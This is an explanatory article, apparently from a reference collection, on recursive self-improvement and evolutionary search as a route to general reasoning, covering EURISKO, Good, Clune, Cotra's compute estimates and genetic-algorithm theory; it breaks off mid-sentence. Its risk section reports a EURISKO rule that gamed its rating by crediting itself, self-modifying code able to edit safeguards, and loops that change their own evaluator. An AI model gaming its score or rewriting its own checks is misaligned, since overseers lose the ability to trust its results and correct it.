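# Recursive self-improvement through self-modification and genetic recombination as a route to human-level general reasoning

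## The argument and its terms

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system changes itself in ways that make it better at making further changes. Some researchers think it could give software human-level general reasoning, meaning the ability to solve unfamiliar problems about as well as a capable person across the range of subjects people can handle. In one version, inspired by biology, a population of slightly different systems exchange parts and survive or disappear according to how well they perform.

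For decades, recursive self-improvement was an idea without examples. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, called it purely theoretical and knew of no software that did it. Experiments are now plentiful. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74 percent of which appeared in 2026. Nearly all of those papers study a more limited process than the original idea, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test and a person audits the results. People disagree about how much this work can show about the original idea.

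### An agent that edits its own tool

An invented coding agent, a program that repairs faults in other software, can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Its *base model* is a trained language model, a neural network whose *weights* are the numbers that training sets. The *scaffold*, which Chen and colleagues call the harness, consists of the prompts, tools, memory and tests around the model, and the order in which they run. One of the tools can only write whole files, so the agent has to write out the entire file again to change a single line.

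Next, the agent works on its own scaffold. It reads the logs of tasks it failed, finds that it often garbled long files while copying them out, and writes a new tool that replaces only the lines it specifies. A change like this, made to one parent to produce a variant, is a *mutation*. The surrounding program then runs the variant on 100 repair tasks, and the share it solves is its *fitness*. If the parent solved 40, the program keeps a variant that solves 46 and discards one that solves 35. It stores the variants it keeps in an *archive*, from which it draws later parents. The archive might also hold a related variant that still has the crude editing tool but always runs the project's tests before submitting its work. Combining one parent's editing tool with the other's testing habit in a new variant is *recombination*, or crossover.

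The part of a system that proposes and makes the changes is the *improver* (some papers say "meta agent"). Here the agent is its own improver, and its later versions inherit the new tool, so the edit counts as *self-modification*. The weights did not change, so any gain came from making better use of the same base model. Most experiments to date also change the scaffold and leave the weights fixed, because a scaffold is ordinary code that an agent can read and edit. Changing the weights requires further training or merging several trained models.

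The scores are also imprecise. On 100 tasks, a score near 40 percent has a standard error of about five points, and the difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of about seven, so a six-point lead may be due to chance.

### Five premises

Getting from the file-editing tool to human-level reasoning takes five premises, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. Software can vary programs and weights and still get something that works. Random edits mostly break a program, so a lot depends on what proposes them. Experiments with self-rewriting agents test this premise for scaffolds, and experiments with merged models test it for weights. The theory of recombination bears on when mixing two parents should help.
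2. A test can score the variants, and the score tracks the ability that people care about. Agent experiments bear on this as well, especially the ones in which the score rose and the ability did not. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement has been strongest where a formal checker supplies the signal and weakest where a system assesses itself.
3. Better variants make better changes. The philosopher David Chalmers, as Yampolskiy reports, relies on a "proportionality thesis", on which more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. Experiments that measure the improver itself test this directly. So, less cleanly, does observation of AI companies, where models now do part of the work of building models. Biological evolution is weak evidence here, since an animal that hunts better does not thereby mutate better.
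4. The process does not stall early. Mathematical theory can identify conditions that would force a stall, and long experimental runs show whether the gains tail off.
5. What the process produces is general. Biology supplies the one known case in which variation and selection led to general reasoning. For software, the evidence has to come from tests on unfamiliar problems.

The conclusion needs all five premises, but the method is still useful if only some of them hold. If better variants do not make better changes, the method is an ordinary evolutionary search, which can still produce a good coding agent. If the product is not general, it may be an excellent programmer that is useless at anything else.

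### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The AI improved itself" can mean several things, and each needs its own measurement. The simplest meaning is that the system got better at a task. Scoring the agent again after the edit shows whether it did, given enough tasks.

A stronger claim is that the system got better at improving itself, or in Yampolskiy's phrase "better at getting better". He excludes gains from more memory or a faster processor, because these don't make the system more skilled at changing itself. One could test the claim by giving the old and new improvers the same starting agent and budget, then comparing what they produce. There is some reason to expect coding agents that get better at programming tasks to get better at improving themselves too, because editing a scaffold is itself programming. A better file-editing tool, for example, may help with the next edit. But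 it could also raise the repair score without making the next round of improvement any easier.

A further claim is that the gains continue, but a system can gain from being applied to itself and still improve only modestly overall. Yampolskiy gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 percent faster, the second 3 percent, and after a few more the gain is zero. Let *k* be the size of each round's gain divided by the size of the one before. If *k* stays at some value below 1, the total gain can never exceed *g*/(1 − *k*), where *g* is the first gain. For the compiler, *k* is 0.15, and the total speed-up never reaches 25 percent. If *k* is 1, progress is steady, and if it stays above 1, progress accelerates without limit.

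People have long disagreed about which of these to expect. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry on recursive self-improvement, thinks the process "should either flatline or blow up", because only a very exact law of diminishing returns would produce gradual improvement. The economist Robin Hanson expects many improvements to accumulate slowly, with no sharp break. Both positions are guesses about how *k* behaves and don't follow from the definition, and a few rounds of an experiment will not settle the question.

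The last claim is that the gains amount to general reasoning. *Transfer*, a gain on tasks or with base models that played no part in the search, is some evidence for this, but it can be weak. For example, an agent tuned on one programming language and tested on another is still programming. Yampolskiy adds a problem specific to general systems. A change may help in one area and hurt in another, so it can be unclear whether the new version is better.

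### Where the idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument more than once. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also noted that a selfish machine might not want to build its own replacement, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead.

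The best-known version of the argument is a short deduction. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But the deduction starts from a machine already well above human level, so it doesn't explain how to reach that level. Yampolskiy notes that some critics have seen a Catch-22 here, because the process may need more than human ability to start. The mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957, had a related idea well before Good's paper. He argued that machines that build machines produce worse ones below some critical level of complexity, but that above it the process can become explosive. The evolutionary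 version of the argument in effect assumes that selection can lift a weak system over that threshold.

EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, was an early attempt to build something of this kind. As Lenat describes it in *EURISKO* (1983), the program consisted largely of heuristics, or rules of thumb, stored in the same format as any other concept, so rules could inspect and rewrite rules. In one run, a rule tried to generalize another by changing an AND in its conditions to an OR. The altered rule was marked as relevant far more often but never truly was. EURISKO deleted it and improved its own method of improvement in a small way by writing several new rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one that forbade changing an AND to an OR.

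EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The program evolved fleets through simulated battles. Its mutations were random at first, but it turned the lessons of each win into rules that guided later mutations. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again, under changed rules, in 1982. Lenat reviewed the results about every twelve hours of running time and removed rules he thought were bad. He attributed 60 percent of the win to himself and 40 percent to the program.

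Lenat made EURISKO's control code editable so that the program could improve its own control code, but every attempt ended in bugs. Edits worked on pieces of code that were a few lines long and whose purpose EURISKO already had on record, but almost never on large opaque blocks. Its predecessor, AM, became less productive for a similar reason. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, fewer mutations produced anything useful. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, likewise stress how much depended on how the programs represented their concepts.

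In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) gave a broader explanation of why learning programs stop before they become generally intelligent. He argued that people learn at the fringe of what they already know, and that EURISKO knew a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. By then he was working on CYC, a project to enter common knowledge by hand, and he expected it to be learning mostly on its own by about 1994. These are one researcher's readings of his own programs, and he conceded that his 1983 account was circular because he had drawn its criteria from the cases they were meant to explain. If he was right that learning depends on prior knowledge, a modern coding agent starts in a much better position, because its base model has been trained on an enormous amount of text before the agent makes its first edit.

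*Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (Schmidhuber, 1987), a Munich diploma thesis that drew partly on EURISKO, comes closest to the evolutionary version of the argument. It proposed that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies for solving it. The system would apply its strategies to themselves, under a pressure like natural selection, so that better ones could evolve. Schmidhuber (2017) later described the scheme as genetic programming applied to itself. Genetic programming evolves programs by mutation and recombination. Here the program that does the mutating and recombining also evolves, and so does the program that modifies that one. Schmidhuber did not get the scheme to work. He wrote that his experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the computers of the time were clearly too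 weak. His later Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help.

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI". LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as a program that starts with minimal intelligence, rewrites its own source code without human help, and reaches human level or beyond after many rounds. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argued that such a program would not have to repeat the course of biological evolution. Evolution adds a part only if it is useful immediately, whereas a designer can change several parts together for a later purpose. And once an AI has any general intelligence, however primitive, it can use that intelligence to build more. Yudkowsky's AI, then, is general from the start because its human designers make it so. His argument explains how generality might grow, but leaves open whether a population of narrow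 systems could ever become general.

### Why people discuss it as a catastrophic risk

One worry is that if each round of improvement makes the next one quicker, a system's abilities could grow faster than people can check them. Tests that were adequate for one version might miss what a version a few rounds later can do. Another is that a system that rewrites itself can also alter, by design or by accident, whatever determines its goals, and its successors inherit the change. Good saw the danger early. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) records his remark that the outcome could be Utopia or extermination. His famous paragraph about the last invention people need ever make ends with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo quotes this condition, but Yampolskiy leaves it out.

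Selection by score also favors tricks, because it keeps whatever raises the score. In a harmless case from EURISKO, one of the first rules the program wrote for itself rose almost to the maximum rating, and Lenat could not at first see why. The rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture. Rules could edit any of the program's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat eventually set aside a small core that the rest of the system could not modify. Similarly, Chen and colleagues see the main safety stakes of current work in loops that run without human review and also change the evaluator that defines "better".

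## The argument from biological evolution

Human reasoning evolved without a designer. Mutation and sexual recombination produced variants, and selection kept some of them. Several hundred million years after the first nervous systems appeared, one lineage of apes had evolved the ability to do algebra. Some researchers argue that an artificial version of this process could also produce human-level reasoning.

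Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues from two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles. The second is that if evolution could do this, people can do it too "before long", by which he means within centuries. He concludes that human-level AI will arrive unless something prevents people from using their abilities, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it. He supports the second premise by arguing that people should get there much faster than evolution because they have foresight and it had none. Chalmers thinks this makes a prima facie case, but he grants that an opponent could say evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate.

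The argument leaves the method open, just as birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible but airliners don't flap their wings. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separate two versions. According to the *argument from problem difficulty*, a problem blind evolution could solve can't be extremely hard for engineers, whatever method they use. According to the *argument from evolutionary algorithms*, computers will soon be fast enough to run as much variation and selection as nature did, with similar results. The case for self-modifying populations is closer to the second, which depends on an extra premise about computing power.

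Neither version has much bearing on *recursive* improvement. Chalmers suggests in a footnote that evolution might count as an indirect example, since less intelligent animals gave rise to more intelligent ones, but the animals did not use their intelligence to design their descendants.

Chalmers separately suggests that general reasoning might come out of a narrower process. If programming ability amplifies itself, with good programmers building better ones, then any kinds of reasoning that improve along with programming would be amplified too, even if nobody selected for them. He warns that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines.

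### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) built a research programme on the evolutionary argument. He wrote that most AI researchers were inventing the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and that somebody would eventually have to assemble dozens or hundreds of them into a working machine. He proposed an "AI-generating algorithm" that would itself discover the parts and how to assemble them. It would have to learn the neural network's architecture, the network's learning rule, and the environments it learns in. As in nature, a slow outer process would produce learners, and each learner would pick up skills within its own lifetime.

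Clune called this the only approach "that we are certain can work", because evolution has already produced human intelligence. That certainty applies only to evolution itself, which by his own account took unfathomable amounts of computation. Nobody knows which features of evolution an imitation that uses less computation has to keep.

Clune considered the environments the hardest part. Programs that play against copies of themselves have become superb at the board game Go and the video game Dota, but practicing Go will not teach a program to drive or write poetry, because the game limits what there is to learn. He wanted an algorithm that keeps inventing new challenges suited to what its learners can already do. One early system generated a growing set of mazes, each of which at least one agent could solve, and Clune and his colleagues followed it with an algorithm called POET. He was highly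 uncertain, but thought this path somewhat more likely than hand design to reach general AI first. He expected hand-designed systems to do better in the near and middle term.

### The price of a rerun

The best-known estimate of what evolution cost comes from Cotra, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, a 2020 forecast of when AI would change the world as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her yardsticks was all the computation that nervous systems have ever performed, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. She took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm:

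- About 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each performing about 10⁴ operations per second, make 10²⁵ operations per second.
- Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

Leaving out larger animals makes little difference. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ operations per second each would add 7 × 10²⁴, slightly less than the worms' total, and people did not exist for nearly all of the period.

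The largest training runs of 2026 are far smaller. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has estimated that most of its 2026 Claude models used no more than 10²⁶, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Cotra's figure is about 10¹⁴ times the GPT-6 Astra run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the gap would close in twenty years, but some of the growth comes from bigger budgets, which can't keep multiplying for that long.

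Cotra gave this yardstick only a tenth of the weight in her forecast, and many readers treat it as an upper bound. Her forecast as a whole centred on the 2050s, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to algorithms, which improved much faster than she had assumed. (It also gives the evolutionary figure as 10⁴⁵, but Cotra's own multiplication gives 10⁴¹.)

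Shulman and Bostrom had earlier counted neurons instead of animals. They gave each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly and multiplied by ten to cover everything else, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a neuron takes between a few operations per second and about 10¹⁰, depending on the detail. They concluded that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. The low end looks like a slip, because the inputs they list give about 10³⁴ per second, or 3 × 10⁴¹ in all, which is close to Cotra's figure. They thought that, for any of these estimates, even another century of Moore's law, the long-running growth in computer power, would not be enough for a straightforward rerun of evolution.

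### Bodies and environments

These totals cover only brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that nobody can compute what a neuron does without also computing what it responds to, so rerunning evolution would also require simulating an environment. The added computation depends almost entirely on how detailed that environment has to be. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second. Running one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds would take 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which is negligible compared with 10⁴¹. At the other extreme, Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list an estimate of 10⁶⁰ for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules.

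A commenter on the forum version of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* estimated how much environment simulation would fit within Cotra's figure. Spending 4 × 10²⁴ operations per second on the environment would barely change the total. That is roughly one high-end graphics card for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface, but only a few thousand operations per second for each of the 10²¹ worms. A decent simulation around every worm would increase the computation required by a factor of about ten million.

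Another method avoids the question of detail by starting from the solar energy that reaches the Earth. Ege Erdil calculated that if natural processes turned all of it into computation as efficiently as physics allows, the total would be about 10⁴⁵ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt thought this far too generous. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ using the efficiency of a human brain instead, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using that of a whole human body. Both of their estimates are slightly below Cotra's figure.

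Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. Abstract worlds, such as games or mathematical proofs, take much less computation. Physical robots wouldn't need a simulated world, but they can't run faster than real time, so repeating the important stages of evolution might take them millions of years. Today's self-rewriting agents practise mostly on programming tasks, where the environment is little more than some files and a set of tests, so the objection about computation is fairly weak for them. Clune's point about Go is then more serious, because an environment that takes so little computation may not have enough in it to produce a general reasoner.

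### Observers always find that they evolved

Every figure so far estimates the computation in one run of evolution, on a planet where intelligence evolved. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. In the first, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life end up with intelligent animals. In the second, workable designs are so rare that only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces intelligent animals. Anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so they can't tell which case is true just from the fact that it evolved there, a problem known as an *observation selection effect*. If the second case is true, even a perfect rerun of Earth's history would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt list a milder correction, also from Erdil, that would raise Cotra's figure by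 up to six orders of magnitude.

How strong the objection is depends on an unsettled question in philosophy, which Shulman and Bostrom explain with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. One of them finds that she is in room 7. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, she should reason as if she were a random pick from everyone who exists. A room number of ten or below was certain after heads and had a 1 percent chance after tails, so she should favour heads by 100 to 1. Under the *self-indication assumption*, her existence is also evidence that more people exist. This favours tails by 100 to 1, so the two effects cancel out.

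If intelligence evolved easily, many more observers like us would exist. The self-indication assumption therefore favours that hypothesis by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any biological evidence against it. Shulman and Bostrom recognize that many people will distrust a principle that answers a biological question with so little biological evidence. It also has the odd consequence that anyone who gives even a small probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it.

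Under the self-sampling assumption alone, neither the existence of human intelligence nor any innovation that human ancestors had to have is evidence either way. Useful evidence has to come from things the selection effect does not guarantee, such as intelligence in other lineages and the timing of events.

### Crows and octopuses

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The lineages of crows and humans split about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 100 million years ago, are another case. Human observers could have existed without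 any of this. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from a primitive nervous system to memory, learning and tool use is probably not very hard.

There are several objections to that conclusion. An octopus brain may work on principles that do not scale up, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess but is useless for other tasks. The lineages may also have inherited some obscure, lucky trait that made intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many groups of animals, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom add that nervous systems evolved only once.

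The largest gap in this evidence concerns the step that matters most for general reasoning, from the reasoning of crows to that of people. Only the human lineage has completed this step, which may mean that it is hard. It may also mean that the first species to complete it prevents rivals from following, as humans may have done by driving so many other animals extinct. The animal record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

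### The dispute over hard steps

The other evidence is how long intelligence took to evolve on Earth. It took more than 4 billion years, on a planet that may stay habitable for about 5.5 billion. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that the closeness of these two figures suggests intelligence is rare. The time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer than the habitable period. If it were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared long ago. It is therefore probably much longer, which would mean that most planets like Earth become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

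Carter's model assumes a series of *hard steps*, each of which would take longer, on average, than the planet remains habitable. Robin Hanson illustrated this with five locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour. The easiest normally takes about half a minute and the hardest 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails, but for the few who succeed, the hard locks take roughly a quarter of an hour each. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take them about that long, so the time spent on each hard step in a successful attempt doesn't indicate how hard it was.

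Earth's history is consistent with a few hard steps in the evolution of intelligence, but not with hundreds. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of finishing *n* hard steps by time *t* grows in proportion to *t*ⁿ. So among planets where intelligence appears within 5.5 billion years, the share where it appears by 4.4 billion is (4.4/5.5)ⁿ. This is 21 percent for seven steps, the figure Hanson gives, and about 2 in 10 billion for a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step is likely to fall in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. That supports the evolutionary argument, though not decisively, because a single step can be arbitrarily improbable.

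Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged the whole model in *Science Advances* in 2025, proposing that there may have been no hard steps. On their account, complex animals could not appear until the Earth could support them, for instance until the air held enough oxygen, so humans arrived late because geological change was slow. An innovation that seems to have happened once may have happened several times, with the other lineages since lost. If they are right, Carter's near-match is no longer a reason to think intelligence is rare, though their model is a rival explanation of the same record and doesn't show that intelligence is common. If they are right, a rerun of evolution on a computer might also need much less than Cotra's 10¹⁶ seconds, because it would not have to wait for oxygen.

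### What engineers can do differently

Natural selection does not favor intelligence for its own sake. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before its learning pays off. Much of the selection in evolution was for other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites that were evolving too. Mutations that are reliably fatal also keep recurring. Engineers can choose what to select for and avoid much of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom declined to estimate how much computation this would save, saying it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP would have to fall by 14 orders of magnitude to match the largest training runs of 2026.

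Choosing the measure is difficult, however. Clune repeats an example from the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium scores zero, so the test gives no basis for selection. A score can also mislead the search by rewarding variants that do slightly better now but don't lead to further progress. Clune observes that nobody would have invented the microwave oven by rewarding engineers for heating food faster, since it came out of work on radar. He accepts direct scoring when the goal is close to what the learner can already do. Shulman and Bostrom suggest tests that gradually increase in difficulty, which would help with the scores of zero but might still mislead the search.

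The starting point has changed even more. Shulman contrasts evolution, which has huge populations and random mutations, with people, who have less time and fewer resources but can use theory and plan ahead. A language model gives the search some of that human advantage, because it can guess why a program failed and propose a specific repair. Because the model can already solve some difficult problems, a hard test can distinguish between variants from the start.

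This is the best reason to think that software could need far fewer than 10⁴¹ operations, but it also weakens the analogy with biology. Evolution shows that blind search can reach general reasoning with a planet's worth of trials. It provides no example of a short search that starts from a summary of human knowledge. Such a search may be much easier because people have already done much of the work, or it may stay close to what people have already written. The history of life provides no evidence about which is more likely.

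## What recombination can add to mutation and selection

With mutation alone, improvements have to accumulate one after another within a single line of descent, whereas recombination can combine improvements from different lines. How much time this saves depends heavily on the problem.

Computer scientists usually study the question using strings of ones and zeros that stand for genomes. A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of such strings and scores each one. It then makes new strings from the high-scoring ones by mutation, which flips a few bits, and by crossover, which takes some bits from one parent and the rest from another.

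### Building blocks and the royal road

John Holland, who pioneered genetic algorithms, explained their promise with the *building-block hypothesis*. It holds that some short pieces of a genome raise the score on their own, so selection spreads them. Crossover then joins these pieces into longer ones that raise the score further.

In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest tested crossover on a "royal road", a problem designed to suit it. Each candidate solution is a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block earns 8 points if all its bits are ones and nothing otherwise, so the best possible score is 64.

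The genetic algorithm competed against a very simple hill climber, which starts from one random string, flips one random bit at a time, and keeps the change unless the score falls. Over 200 runs, the hill climber needed 6,179 evaluations on average to find the best string. The genetic algorithm needed 61,334, about ten times as many. It did beat two other hill climbers, which never found the best string within 256,000 evaluations.

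The main cause was *hitchhiking*. Suppose a string completes its third block while its fourth still contains several zeros. Its high score gives it many descendants, which inherit the zeros along with the finished block. Soon most of the population has the same zeros in the fourth block, and crossover between two such strings can't remove them.

Mitchell and colleagues also calculated how fast crossover could be without this problem. Their idealized algorithm starts with a list of the eight blocks, tests fresh random strings, and immediately splices any newly found block into a saved string. The expected number of evaluations is about 2⁸ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or roughly 700, while the same kind of calculation gives 6,549 for the hill climber. Each random string is a new attempt at all eight blocks, whereas each flip affects only one. Ideal recombination would therefore be about nine times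 faster than the hill climber, but only because the list lets the algorithm identify a useful block as soon as it appears, while a real genetic algorithm has only the score of the whole string to go by.

Better settings recovered some of the advantage. On a 128-bit version with gentler selection, the genetic algorithm reached the third of four levels about twice as often as the hill climber, and much faster. Neither reached the fourth level within a million evaluations. *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (2014) describes one way crossover can help on such problems. A mutation that completes one block and breaks another leaves the score unchanged. If the algorithm keeps the result, the population contains strings with different finished blocks, which crossover can combine.

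### Jumping a gap

The royal road left open whether crossover could be proved to help on any problem. In *On the Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, Jansen and Wegener (1998) proved that it helps on a problem called *jump*. A string's score rises with its number of ones until it is only a few ones short of the maximum. The score then drops sharply and recovers only when every bit is a one. With 100 bits and a gap of 4, a string with 96 ones scores 100. Strings with 97, 98 and 99 ones score 3, 2 and 1, and the string of all ones scores 104.

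Selection discards the intermediate strings, so a string with 96 ones has to gain the last four in a single mutation. If each bit flips with probability 1/100, the chance that the four zeros flip and nothing else does is (1/100)⁴ × (99/100)⁹⁶, or about one in 260 million.

Now suppose two parents have 96 ones each but lack different bits, so they disagree at eight positions. *Uniform crossover* picks each bit from either parent with equal probability, so the child gets all eight ones with probability (1/2)⁸, or 1/256. Jansen and Wegener's algorithm also mutates each child, which spoils nearly two thirds of the successes and leaves about one in 700 children with all the ones.

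If both parents lack the same bit, crossover can't supply it. One such missing bit is tolerable, because the chance that crossover fixes the other six positions and mutation fixes the last is about 1 in 17,000. But crossover between identical parents produces only copies of them, so the search again needs 260 million tries.

Populations easily become this uniform because good strings leave many similar descendants. Jansen and Wegener deal with this by using crossover only about once every *n* log *n* steps, where *n* is the number of bits (about once every 460 steps for 100 bits). In the long stretches between crossovers, mutation moves the missing bits around until different strings lack different ones. For a gap of fixed size *m*, they prove that the algorithm takes at most on the order of *n*² log *n* steps, while mutation alone takes on the order of *nᵐ*.

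In practice, people use crossover far more often than the 1998 rate, which *Lasting Diversity and Superior Runtime Guarantees for the (μ+1) Genetic Algorithm* (2023) calls unrealistically small. Frequent crossover can also make the population less diverse. For ordinary rates, according to *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026), the proofs for the standard algorithm guarantee a gain of only about a factor of *n*. For 100 bits, that would reduce 260 million tries to a few million, if the hidden constants are close to one. The true speed may be better than these guarantees. Dang, Friedrich and colleagues showed in *Escaping Local Optima Using Crossover with Emergent Diversity* (2017) that crossover followed by mutation can itself set off a burst of diversity.

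In the jump problem, the parts also line up. Bit 37 does the same job in every string, so a child can take it from either parent. Lines of a program have no fixed role, so replacing the second half of one program with the second half of another will usually break it. Two descendants of the same coding agent are easier to combine because each still has a recognizable editing tool and test routine. Experiments such as the Mendel Gödel Machine, which recombines agents' programs, need some way to match such parts.

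The figure of 260 million applies to blind mutation. A programmer or language model that could read the string would notice the four zeros and change them all at once. Recombination therefore adds less to a search whose mutations are chosen intelligently, except where neither the programmer nor the model can tell what is missing.

### What selection by score can learn

Royal roads and jump are single invented problems, but the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a general theory of what evolution can achieve in a reasonable time. In his model, a genome encodes a rule for responding to conditions, and each environment has an ideal rule. An organism's fitness is the correlation between its responses and the ideal ones, averaged over the conditions it meets. A class of rules is *evolvable* if mutation and selection can get close to any ideal rule in the class with a population and a number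 of generations that grow only polynomially with the problem size, *n* (as *n*² or *n*³, say, rather than 2ⁿ).

Vitaly Feldman then proved that evolution in this sense is equivalent to a restricted form of machine learning. Instead of seeing individual examples, the learner can only propose a rule and receive an estimate of how well it correlates with the right answers overall. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) sets out his two theorems, which state that any class of rules such a learner can learn efficiently can evolve, and that any class that can evolve is learnable in this way.

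Parity rules can't evolve in this model. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no conditions, all combinations equally likely, and the ideal rule is to respond when an odd number of the conditions on some hidden list are true. A parity rule whose list is missing just one of those conditions agrees with the ideal rule in half of all cases, so it does no better than a parity rule with any other wrong list. Other kinds of guesses don't help much either. The squares of a guess's correlations with all the parity rules add up to at most 1, so it can have a correlation above 0.01 with fewer than 10,000 of the roughly 10³⁰ parity rules.

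A learner that sees individual cases can solve the same problem easily, because each case gives one equation about the hidden list, and slightly more than 100 random cases are usually enough to determine it. Valiant's model already allows any efficient program to propose the mutations, so a self-modifying agent that gets better at proposing them is still subject to the limit if it sees only overall scores. The limit does not apply to a coding agent that reads the logs of its failed tasks, because the logs give it more information than a score.

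Organisms in Valiant's model reproduce asexually. In 2011, Varun Kanade added recombination to the model, as a procedure that produces possible children from two parents. The survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) reports his result that evolution with recombination corresponds to the same restricted learning done in parallel by many processors that share what they find. If parallel learners need *T* rounds of questions, a recombining population needs on the order of *T* log²(*n*/ε) generations, where ε is the error allowed.

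Recombination can speed up evolution. When the questions don't depend on one another's answers, *T* is 1, and the number of generations grows very slowly with the size of the problem. With mutation alone, the questions may have to be settled one at a time. But a single processor could work through the same questions in sequence in polynomial time, so recombination does not make any new class of rules evolvable, and parity remains unevolvable.

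### Sex as a test of parts

Crossover also breaks up good combinations, which makes it odd that sex is so common in nature. To explain this, Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues proposed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2008 that selection in a sexual population favors gene variants that do well in many different combinations, a property they called *mixability*, rather than the best single combination.

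In an invented example, one variant of a gene gives a fitness of 32 with one partner gene and 10 with each of nine others, while another variant gives 30 with all ten. If the organisms copy themselves whole, the combination with a fitness of 32 eventually takes over. If they recombine, and the ten partners are equally common at the start, the first variant usually ends up with a poor partner and averages 12.2. The second variant averages 30 and spreads, even though it never reaches 32.

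By analogy, recombining agents might favor tools that work in many scaffolds over tools that depend on the quirks of one. Such tools would be more likely to transfer to new tasks. However, the theory concerns genes under repeated random mixing, and a search that crosses agents only occasionally selects much less strongly for compatible parts.

### Recombining a language model's reasoning

*Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ideas to text by recombining pieces of a language model's attempts at a problem. The usual ways to get a better answer are to sample many attempts and keep the best, or to grow a tree of partial attempts and extend the promising ones. Both build every attempt by adding text to the end of what the model has already written, so neither can join the good first half of one attempt to the good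 second half of another.

Their method keeps a pool of partial attempts, each divided into steps such as paragraphs or web searches. In the training experiments, 70 percent of moves extend an attempt in the ordinary way. The rest use four operators:

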